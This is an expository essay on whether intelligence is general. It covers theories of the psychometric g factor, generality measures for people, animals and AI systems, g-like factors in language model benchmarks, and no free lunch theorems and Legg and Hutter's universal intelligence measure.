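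The theory explains the effects of brain damage better than Thomson's does, because it allows for injuries that impair verbal processes but leave spatial ones intact. Direct evidence for it is mixed. Psychologists have measured selective attention, sustained attention and speed of decision-making, and found that they did not explain the correlations in the way the theory requires, although other executive processes might.

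Of the four accounts, process overlap theory gives the most concrete picture of an ability that is broad without being universal. Keeping a goal in mind helps with almost any task a person could attempt, including many that no ancestor faced. But a person also needs processes suited to the material, which good attention doesn't supply. People may be able to acquire these processes for any material, or only for some. The theory leaves that open because it explains differences in test scores, not how people learn.

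### Genetic evidence and recent tests

The heritability of g is consistent with all of these accounts, although people often cite it as evidence for a single cause. Twin studies put it between 0.5 and 0.8, which means that genetic differences account for 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in g in the populations studied. In the mutualism model, if separate genes influence each limit *K*ᵢ, the sum of the limits is heritable and so is g. The model also explains why heritability rises with age, since the limits have little effect on abilities at first and a large effect later.

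The model less easily explains why tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the genetic influences on different limits are correlated. They admit that such correlations undermine the idea of the model, though very weak ones are enough to produce the pattern.

Savi and colleagues point out that geneticists have not found a single gene for intelligence. This fits a theory of many processes, but it doesn't rule out a single cause, because thousands of genes could all affect one property of the brain, such as its speed.

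*Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst, 2025) made a more direct genetic comparison. It used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences associated with a trait, to estimate a "genetic g" in three American data sets and one British one. In one model, genetic g affected test scores through the ordinary g factor, as expected if g is a cause. In another, genetic g affected the scores directly, and the ordinary g factor only summarised them. A third model allowed both routes and fitted best in all four data sets, even after the researchers accounted for its complexity. The ordinary g factor carried between 31 and 81 per cent of the genetic effect on test scores.

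That is some evidence against the view that g is only an index. It is weaker than it looks because genetic g is itself a factor that the researchers extracted from correlated scores, so it too could be an index or a cause. Their polygenic scores also covered educational attainment. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) reports signs that educational attainment is connected to cognitive traits by more specific routes than genetic g.

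Recent support for mutualism has not held up well either. Savi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was growing evidence that mutualism outperforms g theory, and *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) found that data from a Wechsler battery favoured a network of abilities over a general factor. The most informative studies follow the same people over time, since mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Ren and colleagues reported such an effect in 2026, after testing 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on reasoning and associative learning.

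Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, checked this claim. They didn't have the children's scores, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough for this type of analysis. Using the same kind of model as Ren and colleagues, they found that learning predicted later reasoning, but the effect in the other direction was not statistically significant. Genuine effects should have changed sign when they ran the analysis backwards in time, but these stayed positive. Another standard model showed no effects, and a model in which neither ability influenced the other also fitted the data very well. Sorjonen and colleagues had earlier raised similar doubts about a 2017 finding by Kievit and colleagues that vocabulary and reasoning reinforce each other.

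None of this refutes mutualism, and a sample of 160 children could easily miss weak effects. Psychologists still can't say confidently whether g is a cause, an index or some of each.

### Whether there is a g algorithm to copy

Krakauer, who finds a similar general factor in language models' benchmark scores, notes that sampling theory, mutualism and process overlap theory all accept g as a statistic but deny that it is a cause. If any of them is right, the brain has no "g algorithm" for AI researchers to copy. Reverse-engineering the brain could still produce an intelligent machine, but researchers would have to copy many processes and how they interact.

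People could have a general learning mechanism even if g is only an index, because factor analysis detects only what varies from person to person. Borsboom and Dolan contrast g with the heart and with the capacity to acquire language, which every normal person has and which scientists can study in a single individual. A learning mechanism that worked equally well in everybody would contribute nothing to the correlations between tests, even if people used it for every task they learned. Someone who believes that human intelligence is universal could therefore accept that g is only an index, but they would need to look for evidence in what a single mind can learn.

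## Whether a strong g factor means a general mind

Suppose a million identical clones could learn to do anything. Their scores on any battery of tests would differ only by chance, so a psychologist who analysed the scores would find no g factor, even though every clone had the most general mind possible.

Pocket calculators are the opposite case, since they can have a strong general factor but a narrow range of abilities. Suppose a shop's calculators range from those that handle four-digit numbers to those that handle twelve-digit numbers. All of them are tested on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of various lengths. A calculator that does well on one test will do well on the other three. If the correlations average 0.95, the first component accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance, roughly twice the usual figure for people. Yet none of the calculators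 can do anything except arithmetic. Adding a vocabulary test wouldn't change the result, since they would all fail it.

The g factor reflects only differences between minds in a population. It can therefore be strong even if all of those minds are narrow, and it can be absent if they are all unlimited, since they would then not differ in ability.

An individual's g score doesn't show how broad that individual's abilities are either. The computer scientist Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks with one that scores perfectly on four and gets nothing on the fifth. Both average 0.8, so they might well have similar g scores, but only one of them has a gap. ("Agent" here means anything that can attempt a task, whether a person, an animal or a program.)

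### Measuring the generality of one agent

Measuring how much an agent's scores vary from task to task can be a misleading way to detect such gaps, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) show in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. In their example, two agents attempt six tasks with four questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, for a mean of 0.625. Agent A scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the others. Agent B has three perfect scores, one score of 0.75 and two zeros. The variance of A's scores is 0.016 and that of B's is 0.203, so by this measure A looks much more general.

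But the tasks differ in difficulty. B gets nearly everything right until the questions become hard, and then fails. A makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it gets every question in one subject wrong. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues think B is more general. No agent with limited resources can solve everything, so they call an agent fully general if it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

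To measure this, they plot an agent's average success at each difficulty *h*, written ψ(*h*), which runs from 0 to 1. They call the plot an agent characteristic curve. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

with the integral running from zero difficulty upwards. An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a capability of 10.

Generality depends on how far the agent's successes are concentrated among the easier problems. This requires a second integral, which gives more weight to success on hard problems:

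*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the problems that the agent solves. If it solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond, this average is exactly half of Ψ, so 2*M* equals Ψ². Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, which makes 2*M* larger than Ψ². The spread measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

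*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

The example gives difficulties only as low, medium and high. Suppose two of the six tasks belong to each level, and each level spans one unit on a scale from 0 to 3. Agent A's success is then 0.625 at every level, while B's is 1 at low difficulty, 0.875 at medium and 0 at high.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| *M* | 2.81 | 1.81 |
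| Spread, *S* | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| Generality, Γ | 0.69 | 3.02 |

The agents are equally capable, but B is more than four times as general.

An agent can gain capability without losing generality. If its curve keeps its shape and moves four units to the right, capability rises by four and the spread stays the same. Generality makes agents predictable. A perfectly general agent that solves one problem will solve every easier one, and the more capable of two perfectly general agents can do everything the other can.

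Because difficulty scales differ, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1. An agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, such as A, scores 0. B scores close to 1, and an agent that does worse on easy problems than on hard ones scores below 0.

These measures don't require a population, but they still depend on the choice of tasks. A calculator that solves every arithmetic problem up to difficulty 8 and none beyond has a spread of 0 and infinite generality on a battery of arithmetic problems. If half the problems at each level are instead about vocabulary, the calculator solves only half the problems up to difficulty 8, so its spread rises to 4 and its generality drops to 0.25. A generality score therefore always refers to a particular set of tasks, and a high score on human tasks doesn't show that an agent could handle any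 others.

### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied the measures to new and existing data from many kinds of test. The table gives some of their results as normalised generality.

| Test | Agents | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
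| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |

The mazes give the clearest example of generality without g. Each participant did 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. No single factor accounted for more than about 12 per cent of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor. Yet some people were very general, solving nearly every maze up to their own limit of difficulty. About 13 per cent of people did worse on the easier mazes, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only some of the mazes.

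In the letter series, participants had to continue a sequence or fill in a missing letter. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet scored high on capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series built on such steps but failed on simple ones built on anything else. The difficulty of each series was calculated with Levin's measure, which adds the length of the shortest suitable program to the logarithm of its running time, and not from people's results. It is rather striking that this formula predicts which series people find hard, though letter series are a narrow kind of problem.

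In the object recognition test, each viewer saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. People were the most general and the most capable. They and the macaques got at least 60 per cent right on all the easiest images, but none of the neural networks did. The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because the range of difficulties was small and the most capable viewers were bound to have steep curves.

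Most of the correlations in the table are positive or near zero. If general ability became more specialised as it grew, the last column would be mostly negative. Spearman suggested something similar when he proposed that g is weaker among more able people.

The figures in different rows are not comparable, so they don't show that programs which classify flowers are more general than people. Even within the iris data, the result depended a good deal on how difficulty was measured. The correlation with capability was −0.32 when the researchers measured difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to another species, and 0.11 when they used the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. For the orangutans and the video games, they worked out difficulty from the agents' own results, so the figures again depend on which agents were tested.

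Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, although simple learning programs were more general than people on one set of exercises. All these experiments measured what agents could already do, whereas Chollet asks what they could learn. Testing that would require tasks that start from the same point for everyone and a difficulty measure that allows for how much teaching each task needs. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues describe this as a research programme for years to come.

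### Whether Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess

The difference between capability and generality matters for a recent argument that human intelligence is not general at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, base much of this argument on chess. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player ever, so he shows how far a human can adapt to the game. But the best computers play much better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people adapt well only to the tasks they evolved to address.

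The comparison with computers shows that Carlsen's capability is limited, but not that he lacks generality, even within chess. He can presumably solve nearly every chess problem up to a high level of difficulty and fewer and fewer beyond it, while a good program's success rate falls in a similar way but at a higher level of difficulty. Raising the level at which success starts to fall increases capability without changing generality.

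Across different tasks, the comparison favours Carlsen. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, equally common at every difficulty. A chess program solves all chess problems up to difficulty 10 and nothing else. A person solves chess problems up to difficulty 4 and the other nine kinds up to 5. The program solves a tenth of the tasks at each difficulty up to 10, so its capability is 1 and its generality is 0.33. The person loses every chess game against the program, but their capability is 4.9 and their generality is 3.33, ten times the program's.

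Goldfeder and his colleagues also suggest asking an educated person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. These requests again test how well someone can do a task, and a person could fail both while having modest ability in everything.

A better version of their argument depends on what counts as difficult. They claim that playing chess much better than Carlsen is *not difficult* computationally. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that people find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. If superhuman chess were objectively easier than walking across rough ground, people would be failing at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. Their curves would then have gaps on the left, among the easy tasks, which is what low generality means.

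Whether this is so depends on how difficulty is measured. A chess program may be fairly short but examine an enormous number of positions. Levin's measure counts running time only through its logarithm, so chess might be relatively easy by that measure. But the comparison also requires measuring walking, conversation and everything else people do on the same scale, which Goldfeder and his colleagues don't attempt. It would also take many tasks, not a single game, to show whether people's failures cluster among the hardest tasks or occur at every level of difficulty.

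### g-like factors in language models

Researchers have also looked for g in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, as a test. In an early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on the website Hugging Face and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. The scores correlated positively and yielded a general factor.

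Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed defining artificial general intelligence as a positive manifold among AI systems rather than a level of ability, since people at every level show one. On that definition, the pocket calculators would have artificial general intelligence. In their study, Ilić and Gignac used the more cautious term "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, meaning what they had learned.

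Those models are now old, but newer ones show much the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

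Krakauer studied how the general factor changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half the entries were missing. For 22 of them, he had scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and he analysed each period separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
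|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that developers had all been following the same approach of larger models and more data, and that their models diverged once they began to specialise.

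The figure of 64 per cent is very weak evidence for this. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the eight models from the second period, the first component still reached about 61 per cent in one run out of twenty. Four models would produce even higher figures by chance, so the last row is compatible with almost anything, including no general factor. He acknowledges that he can't test it statistically. The evidence for the earlier fall is stronger. In an analysis that added a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each.

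Specialisation is one possible reason for that fall, which is Krakauer's main result. Another is that scores on several of these benchmarks were approaching the maximum, and such a restriction of range tends to lower correlations. Krakauer does note that benchmarks lose their usefulness in this way.

He also reports that after he removed the first component, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so what remains adds up to roughly zero for each model. If five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their correlations must average −1/4, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition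 mathematics correlated positively with science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

Even if the general factor did weaken, the models didn't become less general in the ordinary sense. On Krakauer's overall score, where the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-4 scored 58, the later GPT-4o scored 86, and the first reasoning model in the sample scored 100. If every model could do everything perfectly, the general factor would vanish, as it does with the clones. This is a problem for Krakauer's proposal that claims about a model approaching artificial general intelligence should be claims about the correlations between benchmarks. Those correlations exist only across a group of models, and they can be strong even when no model in the group is general.

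### Size, training text and time as common causes

Correlations between benchmarks have several possible causes that don't apply to people, one of which is release date. Later models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations even if nothing else connects the skills. Krakauer removed this trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive, so release date explains some of the general factor but far from all of it.

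The dominant factor in such studies may also reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that it is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac had found that models with more parameters scored higher on their general factor, with diminishing returns. Kearns built a statistical model in which size can influence several separate capabilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and his model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity.

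Model size is a more interesting cause than release date because developers can change it deliberately. Ilić and Gignac mention an experiment in which Google's researchers trained PaLM 2 at four sizes, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters. Performance on 27 benchmarks improved with size, though unevenly. Psychologists can't run an equivalent experiment on human brains. Such an experiment is better evidence that one change can improve many skills at once than any correlation is, but it covers only the skills that the benchmarks test.

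Krakauer also points to training data. All these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their skills rise together even if the skills have no mechanism in common. Models differ in how much of this text they have seen and how much they have learned from it. Since the text covers history, algebra and programming, a model that has learned more of it will do better on tests of all three. Text that every model has learned equally well can't produce correlations, for the same reason that the clones have no g. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on benchmarks. Test questions sometimes end up in the training text, which, as Kearns points out, lets a model do well from memory.

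The population being sampled is also unclear. Psychologists can at least try to draw a representative sample of people, whereas a sample of models contains whatever developers have released, including many slight variants of the same model. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues note that anyone could add copies of a program that solves only one kind of hard problem until those copies dominated the sample. The general factor would then change even though the other programs stayed the same.

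Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to using g in AI at all. They note that factor analysis cannot show what causes the correlations between scores, and that searches for g in machines share this limit. They also repeat an old complaint that intelligence tests are circular, since researchers validate them by comparing them with other intelligence tests. Finally, they argue that any measure of intelligence involves judgements about which behaviour is worth having. Critics of human testing have linked such judgements to racism and prejudice against disabled people.

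Using g only as an index avoids the objection about causes, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept. That objection may also be less serious for machines than for people, since researchers can vary a model's size or training text and observe the result. The objection about values is harder to avoid, because somebody has to choose the benchmarks in the battery, and the general factor can only summarise those.

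### Failures that the general factor conceals

Haznitrama and her colleagues then examined ten models individually, which is more useful for judging breadth, using three tests that neuropsychologists give to people. In one, the participant looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen any box already found empty. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory. The models had a complete record of their earlier moves, but when they had to read the boxes from a picture, several scored close to zero on the harder version. Adding a written description of what the picture already showed raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The best models matched or exceeded people on tests presented as text.

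Some models were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier picture version, but its scores varied widely over three identical attempts. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the study, so these particular failures may not last, but they occurred in the same generation of systems that produced the strong general factor. The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so a gap that most of the models shared had little effect on the correlations.

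Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests people and models found hardest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The other eight models showed no agreement or tended to do better where people did worse. If the versions were arranged by how hard people find them, those eight models would have flat or rising curves, and their normalised generality would be around zero or below. If the versions were instead arranged by how hard language models find them, the same answers would look much more orderly, and people would seem to fail at easy things.

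## What "every possible task" can mean

A generality score depends on which tasks the test designers chose and how they ranked them by difficulty. Chollet's question about g requires including every possible task, which would seem to remove that choice, but "every possible task" has at least three meanings. It can mean all problems, counted equally; all problems a computer could generate, with simple ones counting for more; or the problems that arise in a universe with our laws of physics. An ability could be universal in one of these senses but not in another.

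### All problems, counted equally

Suppose each of three objects has a label, 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. Each of the eight possible combinations of labels is a separate problem. One sensible rule is to guess the same label again if the first two match, and otherwise to guess 0.

| Labels | Guess for the third | Result | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
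|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | 0 | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 0 | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 0 | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | 0 | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 0 | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | 1 | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | 1 | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If all eight problems count equally, the rule is right half the time, and so is every other rule. Whatever the first two labels are, exactly two of the eight combinations begin with them. One ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. A rule that always predicts a pattern will break does as well as one that predicts it will continue. More data wouldn't help. After a thousand 0s in a row, the next label is still 1 in half of the remaining combinations.

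This is a small case of the no free lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace the version for learning to David Wolpert. He proved in 1996 that every learner has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen examples across all problems with two labels. The better-known version concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does unusually well on one class of problems, worse performance on other problems offsets the gain.

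Someone wants to find a coin quickly in three closed drawers, each of which either contains a coin or is empty. They can choose each drawer based on what the earlier ones contained. There are again eight possible arrangements. Whatever method they use, the first drawer they open contains a coin in four arrangements, the second provides the first coin in two more, and the third in one. The last arrangement has no coins. All methods therefore perform equally well across the eight arrangements, provided they never reopen a drawer. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares this condition to scoring a learner only on examples it has not yet seen.

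Which rule does better depends on the weights given to the combinations. Suppose 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six combinations 1/12 each, as might happen if similar objects tend to have the same label. The sensible rule is now right with a probability of 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or 2/3. A rule that guesses the opposite label when the first two agree, and 0 otherwise, is right only 1/3 of the time. If 001 and 110 were the likely combinations instead, the two rules' success rates would be swapped. So a prior can improve a learner's average, but only if it favors the combinations that are actually likely.

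Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. For the drawers, this means that if an arrangement is in the set, so is every arrangement with the same number of coins. The three arrangements with a single coin form such a set, and every method finds the coin after two openings on average. If the coin is never in the third drawer, the set is no longer closed, and starting there is a mistake. Of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements for three drawers, only 15 meet the condition. For four drawers, only 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

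Learning from what has been found can also improve prediction without improving search. With the unequal weights in the table, the three drawers remain interchangeable, so no order of opening them is better than another. But if someone has found coins in two of them, the probability that the third also holds one is 3/4.

Changing the weights improves a learner's average, but it can't make the learner right about everything. Goldblum and colleagues cite another no free lunch theorem that doesn't involve averages. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. For example, the sensible rule fails on 001, however rarely it occurs, while a learner that always guesses 1 succeeds.

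### All computable problems, weighted by simplicity

There are infinitely many problems that a computer could generate, so it is impossible to give them all the same positive probability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give simple ones more weight. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

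Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

The agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, and in round *k* it receives a reward of 2^(−*k*) if its latest action differs from the one before.

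*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. In the example, an agent that always alternates between up and down earns the maximum reward. One that acts at random can expect half as much, and one that never switches earns nothing.

*E* contains all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. These environments may involve chance, since a computer can calculate the probabilities for a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

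*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about one in a billion.

The weights favor simple explanations, which intelligence tests also reward. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the four given numbers, but people reject 58 because its rule is needlessly complicated.

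Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and the program can't exploit even the alternating game. A crude learner that only records which actions brought rewards would do better, because it can find some regularity in a great many simple environments. Legg and Hutter are much less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and they suggest that humans might not score so far above some learning algorithms.

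AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would score highest. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in the formula. After every observation, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. Even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would take far too long.

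Legg and Hutter argue that the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights aren't uniform. That is correct, and it makes the measure the best candidate for an absolute scale of intelligence. Their claim that it is "in no way anthropocentric" is more doubtful.

### Choosing the reference machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it first reads a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes *K* by at most the length of that program. This change is small relative to the length of a very long program, but even a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that some agents could change places in the ranking, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents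 as long as the machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can affect scores as much as possible. Suppose that AIXI, with a particular reference machine, goes left as its first action. Consider an environment where going left first means no reward ever again, and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. A second reference machine can be chosen on which this environment has such a short program that it carries 99 per cent of the total weight. Measured with the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that goes right and does nothing afterwards scores at least 0.99.

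They also show that for any computable agent, even one that never does anything, one can choose a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. If only a fixed number of steps counts, as in a human life, the same is true of any behaviour, computable or not. A human being could therefore come out as the most intelligent possible agent on the right machine, presumably one that had very short programs for things humans deal with, such as faces, tools and talk about other people.

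The choice of prior matters less for a learner that only makes predictions. It sees the next symbol in a sequence whatever it guessed, so a bad prior does limited damage. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a prior on which any departure from a given routine probably leads to permanently low reward. As long as the routine gives tolerable reward, AIXI with that prior never tries anything else, so it never discovers that the prior was wrong.

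Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their verdict deserves some weight because Hutter invented AIXI and helped devise the measure. Still, "entirely" may be too strong for practical purposes, because the proofs use contrived machines that they themselves call unnatural. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. One attempt assumed that computers are more natural if others can simulate them easily, and looked for a stable ranking on that basis, but none exists. Another option is to require a short translation program to and from some standard computer, but that leaves open which computer should be the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts that the measure depends on the choice of machine and defines intelligence relative to a prior, so the most intelligent agent is the one that acts optimally given that prior.

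Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. A weaker standard without weights requires only that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every agent meets this standard, however foolish, because for any rival there is a computable environment that takes both agents to the first point where their actions differ, then rewards the foolish agent forever and gives the rival nothing.

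One kind of universality doesn't depend on the machine. An agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI does, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in every computable environment, averaged over a long enough time. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard of intelligence. To meet it, an agent has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be dangerous. An agent can also meet it by falling into a trap, because it can then easily do as well as is possible from inside the trap.

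### Problems that arise under our physics

If some problems are more common than others in the real world, their frequencies might serve as the weights, and nobody would have to choose a machine. Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real problems share a structure that one learner could exploit.

Most possible data have no structure. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no free lunch theorem. If the labels in a data set are random, a program can almost never predict them much better than chance unless it is long enough to contain much of the information in the labels. For instance, a program that halves the information needed to specify a million random yes-or-no labels must itself be about half a million bits long.

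Goldblum and colleagues tested real data by training neural networks on tables and collections of images, then using the networks to compress the labels. Even counting the space the network took up, the labels for the images and for most of the tables came out much shorter than random labels could have. They also rearranged tables about advertising clicks and flight delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. These networks still learned to predict the labels, and the researchers could derive guarantees that accounted for most of their accuracy on new cases. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained models of the same design.

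This is good evidence against treating all problems as equally likely, and it explains why one kind of learner can handle pictures, text and airline tables. It is weaker evidence about every task in the universe, because people collected these data sets expecting to find something useful in them, much as psychologists choose tests that people can do. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the pattern. A short program can encrypt a message with a short key, so the result has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it may look like noise to anyone without the key.

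Chollet's point that our laws of physics make the universe "a specialized environment" is a reason to think that a learner could do well here without doing well everywhere. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, argues more explicitly that any assumption that helps a learner in some environments must hurt it in others, but that the loss doesn't matter if those others are imaginary universes. For example, a learner that expects the laws of nature to be the same tomorrow does worse only in worlds where they change overnight.

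Hansen nevertheless wants AI researchers to use a narrower set of tasks. He imagines an agent that learns from a teacher's driving directions, some based on a strange geometry in which parallel streets meet. The ideal pupil of that teacher would work out which geometry each instruction was based on, which would be a waste of time on real roads. He argues that machines meant to be useful to people should have assumptions that suit human tasks, and that these assumptions are more specific than those that suit physics in general.

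The argument is about what to build, though, and doesn't show that human minds have only the narrower assumptions. A mind can be specialised for our universe without being specialised for human life. Our universe allows many tasks that human life doesn't require, such as predicting the behaviour of distant stars and designing molecules that no organism has ever made. If human learning extended to all of those tasks, it would be universal in the sense Chollet's question requires, even though our universe is a special case among the mathematically possible ones.

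Chollet concludes that the human mind "is not adapted for the large majority of conceivable tasks". The set of conceivable tasks differs from the set of tasks possible in our universe. If all conceivable tasks count equally, most have no pattern, and nothing is adapted for them. For example, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to give yes-or-no labels to 300 objects, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so almost none of these problems will ever come up. Failing at them doesn't show a specifically human limitation. Chollet also mentions real problems that people handle badly, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and these are much better evidence for his view.

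The third meaning is ambiguous. A task might count as arising under our physics whenever somebody could set it up. Our physics permits computers, and a computer can simulate a world with eleven dimensions or with changing laws, so the set would include every computable game small enough to run, and the specialised character of the universe would exclude rather little. Alternatively, tasks might count only in proportion to how often they occur. The answer would then depend on what someone calls a task and where they look, since most of the universe is nearly empty space. So physics removes a huge number of problems, but the evaluator must still decide how much the remaining ones should count, as in Chollet's formal scheme.

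### What the theorem rules out for humans

The no free lunch theorem shows that no person can beat chance on average across all problems, weighted equally. A companion result, which doesn't use averages, shows that no person can do well on every problem. Both results apply just as much to a rat or AIXI, so they can't help decide whether human intelligence is especially tied to human tasks.

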